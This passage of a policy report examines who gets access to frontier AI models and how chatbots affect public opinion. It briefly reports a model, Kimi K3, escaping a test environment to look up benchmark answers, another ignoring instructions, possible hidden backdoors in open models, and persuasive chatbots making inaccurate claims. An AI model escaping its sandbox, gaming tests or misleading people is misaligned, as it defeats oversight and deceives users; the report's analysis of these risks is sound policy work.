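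An ally can replace computing power it rents abroad by buying other machines, but it has few alternatives if it loses access to the best American models, because only three or four private companies develop them. A commercial decision by one of these companies can leave a country's hospitals and power grids with weaker defences than American ones. The US government could also use access as leverage in a dispute about tariffs or military spending, as it could with any scarce export.

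Britain has some protection because its AI Security Institute (AISI) has expertise that developers and the US government want. AISI tests frontier models and works with its American counterpart. Other allies could build similar institutes, but testing a model informs a government without giving its hospitals access to the model. An ally could use Chinese open-weight models instead, but it would then depend on Beijing for future ones.

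### What outsiders cannot study

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most security researchers could not check the company's claims about it. Two months later, Epoch AI had to compile scattered public evidence to judge whether the model's abilities were overhyped. Policy on access depended on the answer, and much of the evidence came from Anthropic itself.

Outside testing also finds problems that a developer misses or plays down. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. When only the developer and the testers it invites can use a model, nobody else can find such behaviour. Researchers can do most of this work by sending the model requests, without access to its weights. But some safety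 research, including work on how a model computes its answers, requires the weights, and researchers depend mainly on open models for it.

### Do open weights limit exclusivity?

Open-weight models limit how long any developer can keep a monopoly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that they lag the frontier in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. The institute's December test suggests that the gap has stayed broadly the same. The gap can be smaller in ordinary work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

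Open models are also cheap to use. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But running an open model privately can take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill almost 3 terabytes, so a user needs nearly forty H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to load the model. Most hospitals would have to rent those chips from a cloud company, and so would still depend on one.

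The advantage from each model is temporary, but a developer can stay ahead by building better ones. When Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, Anthropic already had better models. A lead of constant length can even become more valuable if progress speeds up. In the skill that *TasteVal* measures, five months of progress at the recent pace correspond to roughly a threefold difference. Researchers measure the lag against closed models they can test, so a developer's lead with its unreleased models is longer by however long it keeps them to itself.

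Developers of open models may also withhold some capabilities. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Constantin reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts slowed the spread of this ability only slightly. Public weights free a bank in Milan from Washington's decisions, but they are also available to people who want to rob it. The Next Web points out that once the weights are public, other people can remove most of the remaining safeguards, whereas a closed laboratory can repair its model after someone bypasses its safeguards.

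### When restriction does more good than harm

Restricting access to a model is easiest to justify when defenders can use the time to remove the danger. They can do this with software flaws, because once everyone has installed a patch, even an attacker with a better model cannot exploit the flaw. This is mostly not possible with biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to develop than a patch and its developers must know which disease to target. But the possible harm is so large that a longer restriction may still be justified, at least until an open model has the same ability.

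The first users should be those whose work protects others. The Linux Foundation and the makers of browsers and operating systems clearly qualify, since each of their fixes reaches millions of people. A bank that checks only its own code has a weaker claim, and a company that wants the model to get ahead of its competitors has none. It also helps to restrict only the dangerous ability and sell the rest, as Anthropic now does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so that customers with ordinary needs, such as a restaurant chain that wants help with its accounts, are unaffected.

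Setting an end date for the restriction matters almost as much. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai, which delayed releasing its weights for two weeks, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register for their strongest security models. Two weeks is too short for most repairs, but a permanent rule stays in place after it has stopped being useful. Withholding Mythos Preview has protected hardly anyone since attackers became able to download an equally capable model. A developer can still restrict a stronger successor, but it should have to justify the restriction again on the basis of the new abilities.

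Finally, somebody independent must be able to test the model and see who has access. Otherwise, outsiders cannot distinguish a security measure from favouritism or from a growing private lead. Glasswing in April met most of these conditions. It had named partners and a stated purpose, and it found thousands of flaws, but it had no end date. The treatment of its foreign partners after 30 June is much harder to defend. The legal ban had ended, the government gave no public reason for the delay, and the hospitals and banks still waiting had less time left before attackers caught up.

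## How could access to frontier models be governed?

In July 2026, nobody outside the US government could look up who qualified for access to Mythos 5, how long a decision took or where to appeal. Published rules could fix that fairly easily. Models that a developer keeps for itself are harder to govern, because officials must first learn that they exist.

### Reporting internal models

Three American states have passed laws that require some disclosure. California was first, New York followed, and Illinois passed the third law, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each law makes large developers send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The laws differ mainly in who checks the developer, as the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety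 Law* (2026) makes clear:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | every three months | every three months | every three months |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes |

The California statute lets a developer specify "another reasonable schedule" instead of the three-month interval, according to the text reproduced in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. California also exempts the summaries from its public-records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

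Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that the California and New York laws give developers a lot of discretion. A developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The state receives summaries instead of test results and has no independent way to check them. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it a little further every day and connects it to more of the company's systems. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company classes each change as minor, it doesn't have to report any of them until the next summary.

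The later audits in Illinois partly solve this problem. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, auditors may see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. But they check whether the developer complies with the law, so a developer with a weak safety plan could still pass.

European officials may learn even less about models that stay inside a company. Kwon and Casper note that providers owe the EU a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Otherwise, officials mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

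*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes that disclosure start earlier. Before first using a highly advanced model internally, a company would write a *system card* describing the model's abilities and the company's safety work on it. Developers already publish such cards for models they release. Under the proposal, the company would share the card with the staff who use the model and selected government agencies, but tell the public much less, partly to avoid encouraging competitors to race. The proposal draws on the rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, where officials oversee the work before there is anything to sell.

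In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal law in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The law would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would count internal use as deployment, so the same safety standards would apply whether or not outsiders can use the model. Developers would have to report every quarter how far they have automated their AI research, with figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviews.

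ARI's plan would require developers to give quick notice of any material change. If AI agents working on their own used 20% of a developer's research compute in April and 60% in May, the developer would probably have to report this within four business days. Government examiners could then inspect the developer's records. ARI modelled these examiners on the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest American banks.

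ARI's plan is the strongest of these answers to the danger of a hidden, growing lead, because someone outside the company would see the evidence early. Its main weakness is that it depends on the government. The examiners would need skills that AI companies pay extremely well for, and they would have to protect very valuable secrets. A government with bad intentions could also use the filings to find the most capable model.

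### A fair procedure for trusted access

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the White House's secret framework for reviewing models. If the group wins, companies may learn the rules, but they will still have no right to a decision or an appeal.

American export licensing is a useful comparison, because it also deals with national security. A company that wants to sell a controlled machine tool abroad applies to the Commerce Department, and the procedure is roughly this:

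1. Published regulations list the controlled goods and explain how officials judge applications.
2. The department consults other agencies, such as the Department of Defense. Under an executive order of 1995, officials must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, though the clock stops while they wait for information from the applicant.
3. Before refusing, officials send the applicant their reasons in writing, as far as security permits, and mention any changes that could make the sale acceptable. The applicant has 20 days to reply.
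4. The applicant has 45 days to appeal against a refusal to a more senior official.

Under this procedure, appeals stay inside the same department, and Congress has exempted export decisions from most of the usual court review. But applicants at least learn that they were denied, and usually why.

Officials could adopt most of these steps for frontier models, but the deadlines would need to be shorter. The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had a head start of 12 to 22 weeks before attackers could download a comparable model. A 90-day decision would have taken about 13 weeks, which is more than half of that head start and possibly all of it. Two weeks would be a more sensible limit, at least for hospitals and power companies that have already passed a security check.

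It is less clear what to require of developers that choose their own partners. Private companies can normally choose their customers. Requiring written reasons for every refusal could also be a heavy burden, because Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need advanced cyber tools. A lighter rule would require developers to publish their selection criteria and let an outside reviewer check a sample of refusals.

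Clear criteria would make favouritism harder. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, and suggests that Congress could also give itself the power to overturn the restriction.

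Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could stop a model immediately in an emergency, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The government would have had until 15 June to defend its 12 June ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the court would have needed substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. The controls actually lasted 18 days. The rule would not have prevented the initial shutdown, but it could have made it much shorter.

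Neither time limits nor appeals work well against informal pressure. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there was no order for a court to review. A disclosure law would therefore have to cover requests as well as orders, though a company that fears the government might still not disclose a request made by phone.

### Access for independent researchers

To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help. Developers' terms of use usually forbid this, so the researcher could lose their account or face a lawsuit. In 2024 several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Computer security researchers have a similar protection in the US, where the Justice Department's policy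 since 2022 has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the federal hacking law.

Criminals can also call themselves researchers, so a safe harbour for research has to protect specific conduct. For example, it could cover testing that harms no real people, leaves other users' data alone and includes a private report to the developer before publication.

What researchers can discover also depends on how much of the model they can reach:

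- **Chat interface.** Researchers see what an ordinary user sees, and can test only a limited number of questions.
- **Programming interface (API).** Their own software sends the requests, so they can run thousands of tests.
- **Deeper access.** They may also see the model's written reasoning, use a version without safeguards or train the model further (*fine-tuning*), which can reveal abilities that the safeguards hide.
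- **Weights.** They can study how the model computes its answers. If they have their own copy, they can also change it or leak it.

Stix and colleagues recommend that outside experts who test a model before the company uses it internally be allowed to read its written reasoning and fine-tune it. The experts would sign confidentiality agreements and, if necessary, work in a secure room at the company. The same arrangement could let researchers study the model's weights without taking a copy away, but it is expensive and lets the company decide whom to invite.

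The EU's Code of Practice already governs some access to frontier models. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. But signatories largely decide how many evaluators are enough, and these commitments don't help anyone study a model that hasn't been released.

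### Sharing with other countries

The June ban also shut out cybersecurity defenders in countries friendly to the United States, and the first group the US government let back in was entirely American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Governments have since done little to guarantee these countries access.

The most concrete scheme of 2026 was Anthropic's expansion of Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad, but the program does not promise foreign buyers the newest models. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration that mentions a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of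 AI. The charter is voluntary and does not require developers to share anything.

An exception in US export law called Strategic Trade Authorization could be adapted to cover frontier models. It lets American companies ship many controlled goods to about three dozen friendly countries without a separate licence for each sale, as long as the buyer accepts certain conditions in writing. Under a similar rule for models, the French government could vouch for French hospitals, which could then get a model on the same day as American hospitals. This would help allies defend themselves in time, but they would still depend on the US government, which could remove a country from the list.

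Kenya and most other poorer countries would probably not be on such a list. Sharing a model's findings with them may be more useful than giving them access to it. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in a widely used program, a clinic in Nairobi can get the repair without using the model, but someone has to install it. Funding technicians could therefore protect more clinics than providing access to Mythos 5.

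### NTIA's test for open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the most open way to share it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, considered whether the government should restrict this. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future.

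NTIA based its approach on *marginal risk*, the added danger from publishing a model's weights compared with what people can already do using closed models and other tools. Officials would choose warning signs for each danger, set thresholds in advance, and consider acting when a model crossed one. They would watch closed models especially closely, because open models will soon have similar capabilities. NTIA called the time it takes open models to catch up the "policymaking runway".

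The test gives a fairly clear answer for Kimi K3.1 Pro. People could already download GLM-5.3, which was weaker mainly in long attacks, so Kimi added danger mostly in long attacks. The test is flawed, however, because its baseline changes with each release. If ten open models appear in turn, each slightly more dangerous than the last, all ten may pass, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Comparing every model with what attackers could do on a fixed date would avoid this.

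Open models also catch up with closed ones quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber abilities. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If lawmakers wait until a closed model shows a dangerous ability, an open model will probably have it before their law applies.

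### Chinese open-weight models

When NTIA was writing, the US government could regulate many of the leading open-weight developers, such as Meta. Now many of the best open models are Chinese, and American law cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. The US government could order American websites such as Hugging Face to remove the weights, but people could still download them from other sites or share the copies they have.

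The US government has more influence over who uses Chinese models at home, where some companies use them. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, said in 2025 that the company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen models. Congress could bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support better American open models.

The case for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems is reasonable. A developer could have trained a model to behave badly in rare situations, and researchers have no reliable way to rule this out. A company that runs the model on its own servers does not have to send any data to China, but it still faces this risk. The case is weaker for a restaurant-booking app, where a hidden fault would do less damage.

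A ban on using Chinese open models would not prevent misuse, because criminals would ignore it. It could also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open model during a breach. Better American open models would reduce dependence on China without hurting defenders, but attackers could download them too.

### Checks on the people in charge

Some of the people who could misuse a frontier model already have access to it. They may run the company or the government, so limits on outside customers do not affect them. Kwon and Casper note that developers inside companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

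Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give each employee only as much access as the job requires, keep logs and set up a board to oversee internal use. They also suggest borrowing from the controls on nuclear weapons, which prevent one person from acting alone. An executive who wanted to switch off a model's safeguards would then need someone else's approval, and the board could see the request in the logs.

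These checks work best against a rogue employee and are weaker against a chief executive who appoints both the second person and the board, so some board members should come from outside the company. Whistleblower protection also matters, because a plot by a company's leaders would probably need help from engineers.

Stix and colleagues also want researchers to develop "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model can and will help a small group seize power. The idea is new, and a good result would be only partly reassuring. Even if a model refused to help with a coup, its helpful-only version would comply, so it would still matter who could use that version.

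Governments need similar controls, and the state laws do little to provide them. The Illinois bill, for example, excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Congress could require agencies to log how they use frontier models and to let independent inspectors read the logs. But intelligence agencies and armed forces would have the strongest reasons to withhold their logs and perhaps the greatest opportunity for abuse.

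### Wider access and the risk of misuse

Giving more organisations access to a dangerous model means that more of them can misuse it or let a criminal gain access to it. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of causing such an incident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. The real probabilities are unknown, but the risk grows with the number of organisations even if each one is careful.

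Several proposals largely avoid this trade-off. Reports on internal models, audits, approval by a second person and time limits on government orders don't give anyone new access to a model. Sharing repairs protects outsiders without giving them the model, although attackers can study a repair to find the flaw it fixes. Written criteria and appeals may let in some organisations that officials would have refused, but may also keep out favoured ones that don't qualify. Safe harbours and secure rooms add some risk, but probably little compared with the value of finding a model's faults early.

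Sharing a model with allies and publishing its weights both involve the trade-off, but to very different degrees. If a foreign bank misuses a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can cut off the bank's access the same day. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot cut off users who misuse it, so it should be much more certain beforehand that the model is safe to release.

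## How does AI affect what the public reads and believes?

AI can affect what the public reads and believes in several ways: chatbots can persuade voters, campaigns can use AI to put fabricated scenes in their advertisements, AI summaries can replace newspaper articles, and millions of people can get their answers from the same few models. Researchers have tested chatbots' persuasiveness in many experiments, but they know much less about the other effects. In those experiments, a ten-minute conversation can change people's political opinions considerably. The effect is far smaller in ordinary use, partly because people seldom talk to chatbots about politics.

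### Ten minutes with a chatbot

In most of these experiments, participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a political statement, exchange written messages with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no such conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues and found an average effect of 9.4 points. Reading a 200-word message from a model moved people by about 7 points, while talking with the same model moved them by about 10. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found that written messages alone change attitudes, even on subjects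 as divisive as a ban on assault weapons. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over generic ones, but it takes a very large experiment to distinguish an effect of 7 points from one of 10.

In the British study, tailoring arguments to personal data added less than half a point to AI's persuasive effect, and ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points. Many people fear personalized arguments and growing models, but extra training aimed at persuasion could add more. It raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Restricting access to frontier models can slow the spread of hacking skills, but it would do little to stop political persuasion.

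Elections are a harder test of persuasion because many voters already have a firm favourite. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants in August and September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Polskie Radio reports that these effects were roughly four times those of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

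Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, participants were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate if their chatbot had supported that candidate rather than the opponent. The difference was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 points in Poland. These differences are larger than the effect of one chatbot, because the two groups moved in opposite directions. In Canada, the share who intended to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5 points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported him. The American chatbots also tried to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but this had no detectable effect.

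Chatbots now outperform professional persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who were paid to prepare, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser.

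In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, but the chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use chatbots to mobilise its supporters even if it converted hardly any opponents.

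### False claims as a by-product

In the 2025 British study, the instructions and training that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction told the model to use facts and evidence. Given that instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot built to persuade as strongly as possible would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim.

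The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. One model that was told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for why persuasive chatbots make false claims is that they have to produce so many claims that they include less reliable ones. A developer could therefore, in principle, build a chatbot that is both persuasive and accurate.

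Users put little pressure on developers to make chatbots accurate. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Errors can also favour one side. A referee's summary in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the peer-review file for the election experiments, notes that the pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one. Nature Asia (2025) quotes two commentators who warned that such uneven inaccuracies can spread "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

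### From the laboratory to a campaign

Some of the effect disappears within weeks. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked Americans about cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants and surveyed many of them again five weeks later. Other researchers have also followed up their participants:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
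|---|---|---:|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | one month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | over a month | about a third |
| Chen and colleagues | five weeks | 38–57%, depending on the measure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | five to ten months | 14% |

A campaign must also get people to talk to its chatbot in the first place. A rough estimate of its effect on the public multiplies three numbers:

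change in public opinion = immediate effect × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

The American tuition experiment supplies all three. The chatbot raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points, or 38%, remained after five weeks. To measure reach, the researchers placed advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw them, 73 wrote at least two messages, which is 0.88%. The result is:

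13 × 0.0088 × 0.38 ≈ 0.044 percentage points

If the advertisement reached 130 million adults, it would gain about 57,000 supporters. If those supporters were spread evenly across the country, about 4,000 would live in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, which Joe Biden won in 2020 by a combined margin of about 43,000 votes.

Even this figure may be too high, because it assumes that a chat works as well in a campaign as in a paid survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of their effect video advertisements keep outside a survey, and the median answer was 14%. If the same were true of chats, the 57,000 supporters would fall to about 8,000.

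The researchers also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote and video advertisements $100. But they applied the most pessimistic expert's figure, 1%, to the advertisements and no discount to the chatbots. With the median figure, the advertisements would cost about $7 per vote. Once people had seen them, the advertisements were about as persuasive as the chatbots. Chatbots have improved since then, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models changed attitudes more than campaign advertisements did.

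### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A company that owns a popular chatbot could try to influence the views of people who already use it every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and let registered voters in three American states get used to it for four weeks. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. One version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another behaved normally for eight weeks, and then users had a single conversation that openly tried to change their minds.

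The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Assigning people to the persuasive version raised the share who encountered at least one argument for the intended side by only 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for those who did. Reaching everybody would therefore have doubled the average effect, but only to a fifth of that of the open conversation. The rest of the gap is probably because the hidden arguments were brief, typically taking up 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

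People who used the persuasive version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The perceived bias could weaken the effect further, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased.

The experiment probably gives a fair estimate of how much a cautious company could influence its users' views. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and added features that encouraged users to discuss the economy, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to persuade.

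AI could still influence people when they bring up politics themselves, but they rarely do. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that 3% of political conversations in April and May ended in advice. It also found that the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primaries.

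### Invented scenes and invented people

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, according to a Poynter count reported by Nieman Lab. This was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies a total of only about $60,000 that year. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about 90% of the advertisements. Some used AI images in place of stock footage, while others were *deepfakes*, realistic fake recordings of real people. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that more than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI.

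The spending shows how widely these advertisements ran, but not whether they worked. Many other things affect an election, so the Democrats' win in the midterms is only weak evidence that the AI advertisements failed, even though Republican groups ran most of them. AI lowers the cost of producing a video but not the cost of showing it to voters, which is often the larger expense.

Studies of earlier elections found that AI had little effect on results. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral AI fakes in Britain's 2024 general election and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections, and found no evidence that they had changed an outcome. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

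These studies could count only fakes that somebody had noticed, and fake people who write text are harder to spot. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as, for example, a trauma counsellor, and users credited them over 100 times with changing their minds. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people. But the experiment shows that a small team can run convincing fake participants for months.

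Fakes can also help politicians deny things that really happened. In a study published in 2024, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this "liar's dividend" on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but generally not among people who had seen it on video. Better deepfakes could make such denials work for video too.

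### Chatbots as a route to news

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. Far fewer people use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 7% of respondents did so each week, as did 15% of those under 25. Many more people see AI summaries above ordinary search results without seeking out a chatbot.

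The best-known test of accuracy is a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and judged about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. An earlier BBC test had found significant problems in 51% of answers, though it used different questions and fewer broadcasters.

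The 45% figure includes true statements with a poor source, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The broadcasters were also judging products that compete with them for readers, and they did not test their own articles the same way. The models have since been replaced, so the exact rates are out of date. Outdated information is one of the easier problems to fix, because a chatbot can search the web. Anthropic used more than 600 questions about the midterms to test whether Claude searches the web when it should.

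Even an accurate AI summary in search results can harm the newspaper it draws on by reducing visits to its website. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. When a summary appeared, they clicked on a source named in it 1% of the time. At these rates, 100,000 searches with a summary would send roughly 9,000 visitors to other websites, compared with 15,000 for the same number without one. Part of the difference may come from the kind of question that triggers a summary, since someone who wants a single fact has less reason to click anyway.

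The analytics company Chartbeat found that Google searches sent about a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute. Changes in Google's rankings and in readers' habits, rather than AI, may explain some of the decline. If the decline continues, publishers will earn less from advertising and subscriptions and can pay fewer reporters, so AI systems will have less original reporting to summarise.

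### The same answer for everyone

When many people rely on the same AI model, its mistakes can be much harder to notice than those of many separate sources, even if the model is just as accurate on average. If a thousand people each ask a different friend a question, and each friend has a 10% chance of being wrong, about a hundred people will get a wrong answer. They will probably be wrong in different ways, and the other nine hundred can correct them. If all thousand ask the same model, they may all get the same wrong answer and find that everyone they know agrees with them.

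Experiments have found that AI can make people's writing more alike. Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better, especially those by less creative writers, so each writer had a good reason to use the ideas. But these stories also resembled one another more than the stories written without AI.

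AI suggestions can also affect opinions. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in 2023 to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their texts and their opinions in a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. Velez and colleagues found a similar effect when they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

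No experiment has shown that AI has made a whole country's opinions more uniform. Users ask different questions, and competing models give different answers. Sources of information were also concentrated before AI. In the 1970s, three television networks supplied most Americans with their national news. Viewers could discuss a broadcast they had all seen, whereas chatbot users cannot see one another's answers.

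### Owners who change the answers

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and said it would publish those instructions in future.

Other changes to Grok were deliberate. In July 2025, Musk objected to Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation and promised to fix the answer. The answer then changed to low birth rates, a subject Musk often raises. The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on a set of political questions and found that changes to its instructions had moved more than half of the answers to the right by mid-July.

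A company can also influence public debate by keeping its chatbot from answering questions on certain subjects. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in 2024, which reduced the risk of errors but also withheld ordinary information. Chinese developers must follow their government's content rules, and their chatbots often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

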